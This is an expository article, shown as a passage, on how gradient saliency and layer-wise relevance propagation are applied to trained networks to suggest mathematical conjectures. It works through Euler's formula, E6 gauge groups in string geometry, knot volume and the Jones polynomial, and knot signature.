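# Gradient attribution as a step from trained networks to mathematical conjectures

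## What the attribution step is and how it is computed

Attribution is any method that scores how much each input, or part of an input, matters to a trained model's prediction. Many such methods come from research on image classifiers, where engineers wanted to know which pixels had influenced the classification. Since 2017 mathematicians and physicists have borrowed these methods to help form conjectures. They train a model to predict one mathematical quantity from several others, score the inputs, and treat the high-scoring ones as a hint about what to conjecture. Any proof that follows uses ordinary mathematics and does not depend on the model. Attribution therefore only has to provide a useful hint, which is a much lower standard than proof, although a method can still fail to meet it.

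### The procedure

The usual reference for the procedure is Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, a paper by researchers at the AI company DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney. A mathematician begins with some kind of object $z$, say a knot, a graph or a polyhedron, and with two descriptions of it, $X(z)$ and $Y(z)$. The mathematician suspects that $X(z)$ goes some way towards fixing $Y(z)$ but does not know how. The work then runs as follows:

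1. Compute $X(z)$ and $Y(z)$ for a large number of objects.
2. Train a model $\hat f$ to predict $Y(z)$ from $X(z)$.
3. Test the model on objects outside the training set, and go on only if it does better than chance.
4. Score the inputs by attribution.
5. Conjecture a formula that uses the high-scoring inputs.
6. Search for counterexamples, and revise the formula if they turn up.
7. Prove what is left.

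In practice, people repeat this loop several times. They may change the inputs or pick new objects on which a conjecture looks likely to fail.

In the first step, the mathematician chooses how to sample the examples, and this sampling distribution limits every later step. Davies and colleagues warn that the later results hold for that distribution and not for all objects of the kind. Wagner's (2023) teaching slides, *Guiding Intuition with Saliency Analysis*, show how this can go wrong when a network is trained to tell matrices that have an inverse from matrices that don't. Random matrices with entries between 0 and 1 almost always have an inverse, so the mathematician has to construct the other kind, for instance by replacing a row with a random combination of the remaining rows. The new row will probably contain entries below 0 or above 1, so a network can do well just by checking for entries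 out of range. Attribution would then point to those entries, which would correctly describe what the network uses but wouldn't help an algebraist.

Success on fresh examples in step 3 is evidence that some relationship exists, at least across the sampling distribution, but we can conclude little from failure, because the pattern may be too complicated for that model and training method. Networks can also fail on simple patterns. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (Williamson, 2023) gives the example of parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. An ordinary network trained on a tenth of all strings of length ten does not reliably get the rest right. Williamson, one of the mathematicians on the 2021 paper, adds that many simple functions in pure mathematics resemble parity in that a small change to the input flips the answer.

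Machine learning is a smaller part of the loop than it may appear. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Davis (2021) split the 2021 paper's project on knots into eleven steps and counted machine learning in only two, the accuracy test and the attribution. People, or specialised mathematical software that people had written, did the others.

### Networks, losses and derivatives

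A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero, and passes the results on. Without the nonlinear functions, the whole network would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. When the target is a quantity, a common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. When the target is one of several classes, the network gives each class a probability, and the usual loss (cross-entropy) is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the loss.

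Gradient saliency is an attribution method that scores each input by the size of the derivative of the model's output or loss with respect to that input. A derivative is a rate of change. If the derivative of an output with respect to some input is 3, then raising that input by 0.01, with the other inputs held fixed, raises the output by about 0.03. Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights, while gradient saliency keeps the weights fixed and takes derivatives with respect to the inputs. Standard software can do this with almost no extra computation.

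Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave an early argument for this idea in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), starting from the linear case. If a model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b$, the size of each $w_i$ is a fair measure of how much $x_i$ matters. A network is not linear, but near any one input it behaves much like a linear function whose weights are the network's derivatives at that input. The size of each derivative is therefore a similar measure of how much $x_i$ matters, but only near that input. Wagner describes the method informally as wiggling the inputs one at a time and watching the output.

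One example gives one set of derivatives. To score an input over a whole dataset $\mathcal X$, Davies and colleagues take an average:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $x_i$ is the $i$-th input and $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of examples. A large $r_i$ means that small changes to input $i$ typically change the loss a lot.

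Taking the absolute value of each derivative stops positive and negative values from cancelling in the average. If the output were $x^2$ and the examples were spread symmetrically around zero, the plain average of the derivatives would be zero, and the input would look irrelevant even though it fully determines the output. However, taking absolute values also means the score no longer shows whether the output rises or falls with the input.

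Units matter as well. Measure a length in kilometres instead of metres and its derivative grows a thousandfold, although nothing about the mathematics has changed. Davies and colleagues therefore rescale the inputs before training, subtracting the mean of each and dividing by its variance. (Dividing by the standard deviation is more common, and it is the choice that gives every input the same spread.)

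### A worked example: Euler's formula

The 2021 paper has a toy example in which everyone knows the answer. Let $z$ be a convex polyhedron, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Let $X(z)$ consist of four numbers, the number of vertices $V$, the number of edges $E$, the volume and the surface area, and let $Y(z)$ be the number of faces $F$. Euler's formula gives

$$F = E - V + 2,$$

or, in the notation of Davies and colleagues, $X(z)\cdot(-1, 1, 0, 0) + 2 = Y(z)$.

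Suppose a network has learned exactly this function. A cube with sides of length 1 has 8 vertices, 12 edges, volume 1 and surface area 6, so the prediction is

$$(-1)(8) + (1)(12) + (0)(1) + (0)(6) + 2 = 6,$$

which is right. Double the sides and the volume becomes 8 and the area 24, but the prediction stays at 6. The derivatives of the output with respect to the four inputs are $(-1, 1, 0, 0)$, and because the function is linear they are the same for every polyhedron.

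Someone who saw only these scores would know to drop volume and area, and that vertices and edges matter equally, in opposite directions. Narrowing the inputs helps only modestly when there are four, but with dozens it can determine whether a person can study the problem at all.

If the scores are averages of absolute values, they come out as $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, which identifies $V$ and $E$ as the relevant inputs but loses their opposite signs. The reader might then guess $F = V + E + c$, and would have to rule it out by noticing that the cube needs $c = -14$ and the tetrahedron needs $c = -6$. The scores also omit the 2, because the derivative of a constant is zero. To a topologist, the 2 is the most interesting part of the formula. It reflects the fact that the surface of a convex solid is a deformed sphere, and the corresponding number for a ring-shaped surface is 0.

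The derivative describes the network's function, which returns a number even for inputs that match no polyhedron. For example, adding one vertex to the cube while holding its edges at 12 gives 9 vertices and 12 edges. No convex polyhedron has those numbers, because at least three edges meet at every vertex, so 9 vertices would need at least 14 edges.

### Output or loss

In their main text Davies and colleagues describe gradient saliency as the derivative of the model's outputs. The formula in their Methods section, given above, uses the loss. The two are related but they are not the same, and the polyhedra show the difference. With squared error the chain rule gives

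$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = 2\,(\hat f - Y)\,\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The derivative of the loss is the derivative of the output multiplied by twice the error. For a network that has learned Euler's formula perfectly, the error is always zero, so every loss score is zero and there is no ranking. If the network has learned $E - V + 2.1$ instead, the scores are $(0.2, 0.2, 0, 0)$, which give a ranking again. Real networks nearly always have some error left, so this is seldom a practical problem. But averages of loss derivatives give more weight to the examples the network gets wrong, which readers of the scores may not expect.

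Derivatives of the output have a weakness when the model is a classifier. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this fact to show that adding the same function of the inputs to every raw score leaves the probabilities, the loss and the derivatives of the loss unchanged. But the derivatives of the raw scores change by the derivatives of the added function. In a classifier for the number of faces, adding a thousand times the volume to every class score would move volume to the top of the ranking without changing any prediction. This seems to favor using the loss, but Srinivas and Fleuret also show that loss derivatives can differ widely between two models whose losses are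 nearly equal.

Later work varies the calculation. *An Upper Bound on the Critical Volume* (2022), on a problem in the geometry of string theory, uses the loss formula, as does Chen and Jiang's textbook *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). *Clustering Cluster Algebras with Clusters* (2022) averages the absolute derivatives of the classifier's output. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) studies a network that sorts curves into two classes using numbers indexed by the primes. The paper keeps the sign of the derivatives and computes a separate average for each class. It also repeats the calculation during training. The scores are noise after the first pass through the data, but by the seventh they are concentrated almost entirely on the small primes, which is a good reason to test a model's accuracy before interpreting its attributions.

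Aliniaeifard and Li (2025), in *How to Use Deep Learning to Identify Sufficient Conditions*, also use the output. Their project shows how much a ranking can depend on what the model is trained to do. They wanted conditions that guarantee that a graph is e-positive, a property from the study of graph colourings that nobody has fully characterised. For every connected graph on nine vertices, they computed 44 invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however the graph is labelled. A first network classified 94.3% of test graphs correctly. They kept the fifteen inputs with the highest scores and trained a second network with a severe penalty for calling a graph e-positive when it is not. The second network never made that mistake on the test set, but its overall accuracy fell to 66.4%.

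The six highest-ranked inputs for the first network were all continuous quantities. For the second, the highest was a count, the number of claws, where a claw is a vertex joined to three others that have no edges among themselves. The rankings may both be correct, since the two networks compute different functions, but someone using them to find which invariant matters most for e-positivity would get two answers. Aliniaeifard and Li plotted the second network's top four inputs and arrived at two conjectures, then found that existing results already covered both.

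### Other ways to score the inputs

The most direct alternative is to remove part of the input and record how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this by covering portions of an image, and one can do the same to a column in a table of invariants. Stepwise selection starts with no inputs and adds, at each round, the one that improves the prediction most. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, giving each unit a share that reflects its contribution. Craven, Jejjala and Kar (2020), in *Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula*, used it to get from a network to a short formula for the volume of a knot. Simpler models offer more direct ways to score their inputs. A linear model has its weights, and a decision tree, which predicts through a chain of yes-or-no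 questions about the inputs, can credit each input with the improvement its questions bring. These scores are called feature importance. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, recommends trying simple models first because they often do as well as deep networks on structured mathematical data.

These methods measure different things, so their scores are not interchangeable. Relevance propagation aims for shares that add up to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of the field, points out that gradient saliency lacks this property. Gradient saliency does guarantee a score of zero for any input whose derivative is zero everywhere. For the cube, the signed derivatives add up to 0, while the prediction is 6. Gradient saliency can therefore be used to rank inputs, but not to determine what fraction of the output each one accounts for.

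### Reliability and human concepts

Williamson reports in a footnote that the plain gradient method is apparently "very brittle" in real-world applications. A mathematician can check the ranking by retraining from a different random start to see whether it holds, or by training a new model on only the high-scoring inputs to see whether it stays accurate. If the new model does stay accurate, the chosen inputs are enough for the prediction, but other sets of inputs might have been enough too. Published projects vary a good deal in how many checks they include.

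The other question is how much of the discovery people had already made before the scores were computed. Unlike pixels, the inputs in a mathematical dataset are usually concepts that somebody defined, often long ago, and somebody chose to include. If the number of edges were left out of Euler's example, the formula could not be found, since a triangular prism and an octahedron both have six vertices but have five and eight faces. The network would still train, but the scores would cover only vertices, volume and area.

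The choice of input format affects how easily a network learns. Williamson describes a network that receives a permutation of 35 numbers as a list and learns in seconds to predict where the list steps downwards. When trained to predict the same information about the inverse permutation, the same network gets almost no answers right, even after long training. Writing the permutation as a matrix of zeros and ones makes the two tasks equally easy.

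Davis objects to the claim that networks guide intuition. In his view, a mathematician gets a success rate and a list of features that seem to matter from the network, and the understanding has to come from elsewhere. Williamson is more positive, and thinks deep learning helps most with the intuitive side of the work, such as spotting patterns and guessing where a counterexample might lie. They disagree less than they seem to, because Davis accepts that advice about which features matter is useful. How useful it is depends on whether the mathematicians could have named those features without the network, which varies from case to case.

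## Two early cases: gauge groups in string geometry and the volume of a knot

In *Machine Learning in the String Landscape*, Carifio, Halverson and colleagues (2017) studied the shapes that string theory allows for the extra dimensions of space, and they ended with a theorem. They had largely picked out the important features before they trained anything. Ju and Dong (2026), in their survey *AI for Mathematics*, list the result among the first conjectures formed with the help of machine learning. A series of papers on knots, begun in 2019, used neural networks and a more elaborate attribution method, and led to an approximate formula.

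### A linear model's weights are its derivatives

String theory needs more dimensions of space than the three we see, and the shape of the extra ones determines which forces exist. Each force has a symmetry group, called its gauge group. Physicists had found a method that produces about $4 \times 10^{755}$ such shapes. That is too many to list, so Carifio and colleagues worked with random samples.

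The recipe starts from a fixed solid that has 38 marked points and a surface divided into triangles. It adds a "tree", a set of new points called leaves, to every triangle and every edge. Each leaf on a triangle is a sum $v = av_1 + bv_2 + cv_3$, where $v_1, v_2, v_3$ are the triangle's corners and $a, b, c$ are whole numbers. For a leaf on an edge, the sum uses only the edge's two endpoints. The height of a leaf is $a+b+c$, which is at most 6. The 38 original points count as leaves of height 1. Any leaf can carry a gauge group.

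As a trial run, Carifio and colleagues predicted the rank of the whole gauge group, a whole number that measures its size, from the numbers $H_1, \dots, H_6$ of leaves at each height. Linear regression gave

$$\text{rank} \approx 302.54 + 0.0000H_1 + 3.9996H_2 + 1.9989H_3 + 1.0007H_4 + 0.0014H_5 + 0.0012H_6.$$

The derivatives of a linear function are its weights, as with Euler's formula, so gradient saliency would return these same six numbers for every geometry and need not be computed. When rounded, the weights suggest that a leaf of height 2 adds 4 to the rank, a leaf of height 3 adds 2, a leaf of height 4 adds 1, and higher leaves add nothing.

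The weight on $H_1$ is zero, but leaves of height 1 matter more than any others. Nearly all of them carry the group E8, which has rank 8. Every geometry in the sample has exactly 38 leaves of height 1, so the regression could not isolate a weight for them, and their contribution went into the constant term ($38 \times 8 = 304$). Carifio and colleagues recovered the 8 from what they already knew about the geometry. A version of the resulting formula had already been proved, so this tested the method on a known answer.

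### When E6 appears

The new result is about E6, a gauge group that may matter for whether a geometry can reproduce the particles we observe. Nobody knew what made E6 appear, but in random samples it turned up in about one in a thousand geometries, always at the vertex $(1,-1,-1)$, one of the 38 points.

Carifio and colleagues first trained models on the heights of the trees, which worked less well than they had expected. They then returned to the rule that determines the gauge group. Roughly, certain lattice points must pass a test against every leaf, and a leaf with many copies of the vertex is more likely to eliminate one. So for each of the 38 points they recorded the largest coefficient $a_{\max}$ with which the point enters any leaf and the number $n$ of leaves that reach that maximum, which gave 76 inputs.

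A model that always predicts "no E6" is right 99.9% of the time on random geometries. To avoid training such a model, they built a set of 20,000 geometries, half of them with E6. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, reached 99.4% accuracy on held-out examples from this set. A factor analysis, which looks for the combinations of inputs that carry the information, then found that only two of the 76 inputs, $a_{\max}$ and $n$ for the vertex where E6 appears, had non-negligible weight. Models retrained on those two numbers did at least as well as before.

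The list of predictions that Carifio and colleagues published is enough to work out the weights. The model computes approximately

$$s = 4.1\,a_{\max} - 0.6\,n - 12.5$$

and predicts E6 when $s$ is negative. The derivatives of $s$ are 4.1 and −0.6 everywhere. Even the loss version of gradient saliency would give the same ranking, because it multiplies both weights by the same prediction error.

The weights alone could still mislead, because the two variables have different ranges. Per unit, $a_{\max}$ affects $s$ about seven times as much as $n$ does. But $a_{\max}$ took only the values 4 and 5 in the data, while $n$ ran from 5 to 24 when $a_{\max}$ was 4, which is enough to move $s$ by 11. The data contained only 32 distinct pairs, so the researchers could read through all the predictions. The model predicted "no" for every pair with $a_{\max} = 5$ and "yes" for 18 of the 20 pairs with $a_{\max}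 = 4$. The researchers conjectured that $a_{\max} = 5$ rules out E6, and that $a_{\max} = 4$ allows it and makes it more likely than not.

### The proof, and an error that came from the sample

The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. It rests on two assumptions taken from the samples: that the group at the vertex is nearly always E6, E7 or E8, and that E6 occurs only when the lattice point $m = (-2,0,0)$ survives. To survive, $m$ has to satisfy $m \cdot v + 6 \ge 0$ for every leaf $v$. The product of $m$ with the special vertex is −2, and with every other marked point it is 0 or 2. For a leaf that contains the vertex $a$ times, this gives

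$$m \cdot v + 6 = 6 - 2a + bB + cC, \qquad B, C \in \{0, 2\}.$$

If $a = 5$, the height limit allows only one other corner, so the total is at most $6 - 10 + 2 = -2$ and $m$ does not survive. If $a$ is never more than 3, the total is at least 0 and $m$ survives. If $a = 4$, the total is $-2 + bB + cC$, so whether $m$ survives depends on which corners the leaf uses.

For the triangulation in their samples, Carifio and colleagues could then calculate how often E6 occurs. Eighteen edges meet at the vertex. On nine of them a leaf with $a = 4$ is fatal, and 36 of the 82 possible edge trees have one. On the other nine only a leaf with $a = 5$ is fatal, and 18 of the 82 trees have one. The probability of E6 is therefore

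$$\left(\tfrac{46}{82}\right)^9\left(\tfrac{64}{82}\right)^9 \approx 0.00059,$$

or about 1,183 cases in two million. Five fresh samples of two million gave 1,183, 1,181, 1,194, 1,125 and 1,195.

The same numbers show that part of the original conjecture was wrong. The chance that no edge at the vertex has a leaf with $a = 5$ is $(64/82)^{18}$, or about 1.2%. Dividing 0.059% by that gives 5%, so only about one in twenty random geometries without such a leaf has E6. "More likely than not" held in the training set, where the researchers had raised the share of E6 to a half, but not in the random geometries they wanted to understand. This also explains why the model's accuracy fell to 98.8% on random geometries, below that of always answering "no". The final theorem omits the "more likely than not" claim.

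The weight on $n$ also has the wrong sign. In the model, more leaves at the maximum make E6 more likely, but the proof shows that an extra leaf can only eliminate $m$. This is probably because geometries with $a_{\max} = 5$ tend to have few leaves at that maximum, so the model used a low $n$ as a second sign that $a_{\max}$ was 5. Attribution had found the right vertex and the right quantity, $a_{\max}$, but the researchers needed the proof to get the details right.

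### Predicting the volume of a knot

A knot, in mathematics, is a closed loop in space. The Jones polynomial is an invariant that one can compute from a drawing of the knot by a fixed rule. For the figure-eight knot it is

$$J(q) = q^{-2} - q^{-1} + 1 - q + q^2.$$

The hyperbolic volume of a knot is the volume of the space that remains when the knot is removed, measured in hyperbolic geometry, which is negatively curved. For most knots, this space has exactly one such geometry, and its volume is finite. For the figure-eight knot, the volume is about 2.03.

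Mathematicians suspect a link between the two. The Jones polynomial is the first in an infinite sequence of "coloured" Jones polynomials $J_n$, starting at $n = 2$. According to the volume conjecture, the volume is the number that

$$\frac{2\pi}{n}\,\log\big|J_n(q_n)\big|, \qquad q_n = e^{2\pi i/n},$$

approaches as $n$ grows.

In 2000 the mathematician Nathan Dunfield noticed that, for one large class of knots, the volume grows roughly in line with $\log|J(-1)|$, where $J$ is the ordinary Jones polynomial. The conjecture does not imply that this polynomial should give a good estimate by itself.

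Jejjala, Kar and Parrikar (2019), in *Deep Learning the Hyperbolic Volume of a Knot*, gave a network the whole polynomial, written as 18 numbers: its lowest and highest powers and up to 16 coefficients. They used 313,209 knots whose simplest drawings have at most 15 crossings, and trained on a tenth of them. On the rest, the predicted volume was off by 2.45% on average. But when they trained only on the quarter of knots with the smallest volumes, the error on the others rose to 12.8%, about what one gets by guessing the average volume every time.

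Some error is unavoidable, because different knots can have the same Jones polynomial. Jejjala and colleagues found that the volumes of such knots differ by 2.83% on average. A predictor whose only input is the polynomial must return the same volume for every knot that shares it. Suppose two knots share a polynomial and have volumes 20 and 20.6. Whatever number the predictor returns, its two errors add up to at least 0.6, so they average at least 0.3, or about 1.5%.

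The papers in this series cite the 3% figure as evidence that the network is close to the best possible. The example shows that this is slightly generous to the network, because the unavoidable error for two knots with the same polynomial is only half the difference between their volumes, and a polynomial that belongs to only one knot forces no error. The network may have had some room to improve, though probably not much.

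### Layer-wise relevance propagation, step by step

The 2019 network had 12,000 parameters, and nobody could read a formula from them. To find one, Craven and colleagues changed the inputs and then used layer-wise relevance propagation. They replaced the polynomial's coefficients with its values at roots of unity, which are evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. They took this idea from physicists' work on the volume conjecture. They trained 18 networks, each with a different spacing of the points.

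For one knot, the method works as follows:

1. Run the knot's numbers through the trained network and record the output of every unit, called its activation.
2. Give the network's final output a relevance of 1.
3. For each unit $k$ in the current layer, work out what each unit $j$ in the layer before contributed to its sum. This is the activation $a_j$ times the connecting weight $W_{jk}$, plus an equal share of the unit's constant term $b_k$.
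4. Divide the relevance of unit $k$ among the earlier units in proportion to those contributions.
5. Add up what each earlier unit has received, and repeat until the relevance reaches the inputs.

As a formula, with $N$ units in the earlier layer,

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_jW_{jk} + b_k/N}{\sum_l a_lW_{lk} + b_k}\,R_k.$$

Suppose a unit receives activations 2 and 1 through weights 3 and 2, and has a constant term of 2. Its sum is $6 + 2 + 2 = 10$. Splitting the constant equally between the inputs gives contributions of $6 + 1 = 7$ and $2 + 1 = 3$, so their relevances are 0.7 and 0.3. The derivatives with respect to the inputs are 3 and 2. If the second activation dropped to zero, its derivative would still be 2, but its relevance would fall to 1/8, all of it from the constant term. Unlike a derivative, relevance measures how much of the present output came through an input.

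Craven and colleagues displayed the scores for ten knots at a time as a coloured grid, and the same few inputs stood out for most knots. All were values of the polynomial at points on the circle with angles between $0.6\pi$ and $\pi$. When the researchers retrained each network on only these inputs, most errors hardly changed. One rose from 2.38% to 2.4%, and the worst case rose from 3.51% to 4.39%, each measured in a single run.

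The chosen inputs were therefore enough, but at least one of them was not needed. In four of the six networks that received it, the list of relevant inputs includes the value of the Jones polynomial at $q = e^{2\pi i/3}$, which is known to equal 1 for every knot. For the figure-eight knot, $q + q^{-1}$ and $q^2 + q^{-2}$ are both −1 there, which gives $-1 + 1 + 1 = 1$. An input that never changes cannot help distinguish one volume from another, but it can act as an extra constant inside the network. Relevance propagation assigns it relevance because the method divides up the whole output, including the part that is the same for all knots. The regression for the gauge group's rank had the opposite problem, since it gave no weight to a constant input that accounted for about 304 units of the answer.

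### The short formula

The simplest of the networks had only one relevant point, $e^{4\pi i/5}$. Craven and colleagues found that they could discard the direction of the complex value there and keep only its size without losing accuracy. That left one number for each knot, and they could plot it against the volume. The plot looked like a logarithm. They fitted one, did the same at other points that had scored well, and obtained their best result at $e^{3\pi i/4}$:

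$$\text{volume} \approx 6.20\,\log\!\big(|J(e^{3\pi i/4})| + 6.77\big) - 0.94.$$

The table compares its mean error with those of the alternatives. The errors for the formulas and the average cover 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings, and the error for the 2019 network covers knots with up to 15.

| Predictor | Mean error |
|---|---|
| The average volume, for every knot | 11.97% |
| Fitted logarithm at $q = -1$, Dunfield's point | 6.16% |
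| Fitted logarithm at $e^{4\pi i/5}$ | 3.33% |
| Fitted logarithm at $e^{3\pi i/4}$ | 2.86% |
| Network given only the size of $J(e^{3\pi i/4})$ | 3.45% |
| 2019 network, given the whole polynomial | 2.45% |

With three fitted constants, the formula comes within half a percentage point of the full network and does better than a network given the same single number.

The formula does poorly on simple knots, which the average doesn't show. For the figure-eight knot, $|J(e^{3\pi i/4})|$ is about 2.41 and the formula gives 12.8, but the true volume is 2.03. The formula can never give less than 10.9, its value when $|J|$ is zero. Over four-fifths of the knots in the data have exactly 16 crossings, and the fit mostly describes those.

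It is also unclear how much the attribution contributed. Once they had the logarithm, Craven and colleagues refitted it at every angle from 0 to $\pi$ and found the lowest error, 2.83%, at 2.3, close to $3\pi/4$ (about 2.36). Dunfield had already used a logarithm at −1, so someone who thought of moving the point around the circle could have found the formula with that scan and no network. However, attribution gave Craven and colleagues a reason to look there.

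### A search across 53 invariants

Craven, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants*, automated the prediction step. They took 53 invariants from a public database and trained a network to predict one invariant from one, two or three others, in about 199,330 combinations. To isolate relations that need several inputs, they excluded any combination in which fewer inputs already gave 80% accuracy.

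Few interesting relations were left, because most of the strong ones related one invariant to one other, and the exceptions were often easy to explain. In some exceptions, for example, one input gave the size of a number and another gave its sign. Some of the single-input relations were new, such as one between an integer called $\tau$ and the longitude length, a measurement of the geometry near the knot. A network predicted the length from $\tau$ with 86.97% accuracy. Predicting the average length for each value of $\tau$ was almost as accurate, at 86.89%, so the network had learned little beyond these averages.

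When one input is enough to predict the output, there are no inputs to rank, and a plot can replace attribution. But the filter could also hide relations in which one invariant gives a good estimate and others account for its error. The 2021 theorem on knot signatures has this form.

The 2022 project used relevance propagation again, and the result shows that an attribution method can only score the inputs a network is given. The researchers wanted to predict $\varepsilon$, an invariant that is −1, 0 or 1, from values of the Jones polynomial at five randomly chosen complex numbers. One of them, $-0.98 + 0.88i$, consistently scored highest, and a network trained on it alone was 82% accurate. The researchers then tried a grid of points one by one and reached 96% with $-0.6 + 0.1i$, which relevance propagation could not have found because it was not among the inputs.

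### Why only one case ended in a theorem

The E6 question had an exact answer. Physicists already knew the rule that determines the gauge group, the inputs came from that rule, and for most geometries $a_{\max}$ is enough to determine the answer. The volume of a knot, however, cannot be computed exactly from the Jones polynomial alone, because knots with the same polynomial can have different volumes. An approximate formula can at best come with a proven bound on its error, and Craven and colleagues had neither a sharp bound nor a full explanation of why their formula works. They also proposed a modified volume conjecture whose sequence would approach the volume steadily from the start, but found that the sequence narrowly fails to do so for a knot with seven crossings.

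Later work has produced a more precise conjecture, but apparently no proof of the formula. In *Colored Jones Polynomials and the Volume Conjecture*, Hughes, Jejjala and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with the next polynomial in the sequence, $J_3$. A network predicted the volume with 99.34% accuracy, and a formula using the value of $J_3$ at $e^{8\pi i/15}$ did nearly as well. The drop in error from about 2.5% to under 1% suggests that the earlier networks were limited more by the information in their input than by their ability to learn from it. From the best evaluation points for $J_2$ and $J_3$, they conjectured the best point for every $n$, then used it to restate the volume conjecture in a form that converges faster on the knots they could test.

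The volume conjecture remains open in general. *The asymptotic behaviors of the colored Jones polynomials of the figure eight-knot* (2023) reports proofs of a refined version for the figure-eight knot and for hyperbolic knots with at most seven crossings. These knots are much simpler than most of those in the machine-learning data. The proofs also concern the limiting behavior of the whole sequence of colored Jones polynomials, so they don't bound the error of a formula that uses only the first term.

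## Knot signature and hyperbolic geometry

The 2021 paper by Davies and colleagues applied gradient saliency to another problem about hyperbolic knots, and this project did end in a theorem. The theorem connects the signature, an integer that comes from algebra, with the geometry of the space outside the knot. Gukov, Halverson and Ruehle (2024), in *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture*, write that the result surprised some topologists because the two kinds of invariant had seemed very different.

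### Who chose the question

According to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Becomes a Mathematical Collaborator* (2022), the project grew out of a 2018 conversation between Williamson and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They settled on knot theory, where data are plentiful, and Williamson suggested that DeepMind contact Marc Lackenby, a knot theorist at Oxford. Lackenby and his colleague András Juhász wanted to find links between families of invariants that mathematicians usually study separately.

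DeepMind's researchers computed invariants for more than two million knots and looked for ones that predicted others. They found many patterns, but Lackenby recalls that quite a few "were either known or were known not to be true", and the two mathematicians threw those out. The team eventually settled on predicting the signature from the geometry. Davies and colleagues say they chose the signature because mathematicians understand it well, software can compute it quickly even for large knots, and it is an integer, which makes it an easy target for a network.

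Choosing the signature over similar integer invariants, such as $\tau$ and $s$, probably mattered little. In the dataset used in *On the Learnability of Knot Invariants* (2025), which covers knots with up to 13 crossings, $s$ equals minus the signature for about 95% of knots and equals $2\tau$ for all of them. A network trained to predict $s$ would probably have led to much the same scores, so it would be hard to tell from the data alone which of these invariants is most closely related to the geometry.

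### The signature

In *Artificial Intelligence in Knot Theory*, Adams traces the signature to Hale Trotter's 1962 definition. To compute it, we take a two-sided surface whose only edge is the knot and choose a basic set of loops on the surface. For each pair of loops, we push one slightly off the surface and count how many times it winds around the other. The counts form a matrix $V$. The signature $\sigma$ is the number of positive eigenvalues of $V + V^T$ minus the number of negative ones.

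For the figure-eight knot and for one version of the trefoil, the simplest knot, suitable loops give

$$\begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The figure-eight's matrix has eigenvalues $\sqrt5$ and $-\sqrt5$, so the knot's signature is 0. The trefoil's matrix has eigenvalues −1 and −3, so its signature is −2. A knot's signature is always even, and taking the knot's mirror image changes the sign of the signature.

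Topologists care about the signature $\sigma$ because it constrains the surfaces a knot can bound in four dimensions. Ordinary space is the boundary of a four-dimensional half-space, and every knot is the edge of some surface inside that half-space. A knot's 4-ball genus is the smallest number of handles such a surface can have, and Kunio Murasugi proved in 1965 that it is at least $|\sigma|/2$.

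### The geometric inputs

When we remove a hyperbolic knot from space, the geometry near the missing knot forms an infinitely long, narrowing end called a cusp. If we enlarge the cusp until it touches itself, its boundary is a flat torus, which we can picture as a parallelogram with opposite sides glued together. One side is the meridian, a loop that goes once around the knot like a ring around a rope, and the other is the longitude, which runs once along the knot.

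We can place the parallelogram in the complex plane with one corner at 0 and the longitude along the positive real axis. The longitude then ends at a positive number $\lambda$, called the longitudinal translation, and the meridian ends at a complex number $\mu = a + bi$ with $b > 0$, called the meridional translation. For the knot labeled $6_1$ in knot tables, $\lambda$ is about 3.93 and $\mu$ is about $0.72 + 1.02i$.

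The published chart of attribution scores has twelve inputs:

| Input | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Longitudinal translation $\lambda$ | Length of the longitude |
| Real part $a$ of $\mu$ | How far the meridian leans along the longitude |
| Imaginary part $b$ of $\mu$ | Height of the parallelogram |
| Cusp volume | Volume of the enlarged cusp |
| Volume | Hyperbolic volume of the whole space outside the knot |
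| Injectivity radius | Half the length of the shortest loop outside the cusp that cannot shrink to a point |
| Short geodesic, real part | Length of a short closed geodesic (a path that is locally as short as possible) |
| Short geodesic, imaginary part | How much the space rotates along that geodesic |
| Chern–Simons invariant | A number that comes from integrating over the geometry |
| Symmetry group | The symmetries of the space |
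| Torsion degree | Degree of a polynomial that comes from the hyperbolic structure |
| Adjoint torsion degree | Degree of a related polynomial |

Quanta Magazine reports 30 inputs. The difference may arise partly because the network receives a category such as the symmetry group as several numbers, while the chart shows only the highest of their scores.

Mathematicians had already defined all twelve quantities, and the DeepMind team could compute them with SnapPy, a standard program for hyperbolic geometry. Some of the quantities overlap. For example, the cusp volume is exactly $\lambda b/2$, because the area of the parallelogram is $\lambda b$ and the volume of a cusp is half the area of its boundary. When the space contains a very short closed geodesic, the injectivity radius is half the length of the shortest one. If two inputs overlap, a network can use either, and the scores may then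 reflect which one it happened to use.

A mathematician could also have narrowed the list before training anything. Taking the mirror image of a knot changes the sign of its signature. Among the inputs, only $a$, the Chern–Simons invariant and the imaginary part of the short geodesic also change sign, while the rest stay the same. A model without any of these three could not distinguish a knot from its mirror image, so it could not get the sign of the signature right for both. At least one of the three therefore had to matter, but it was not yet clear which.

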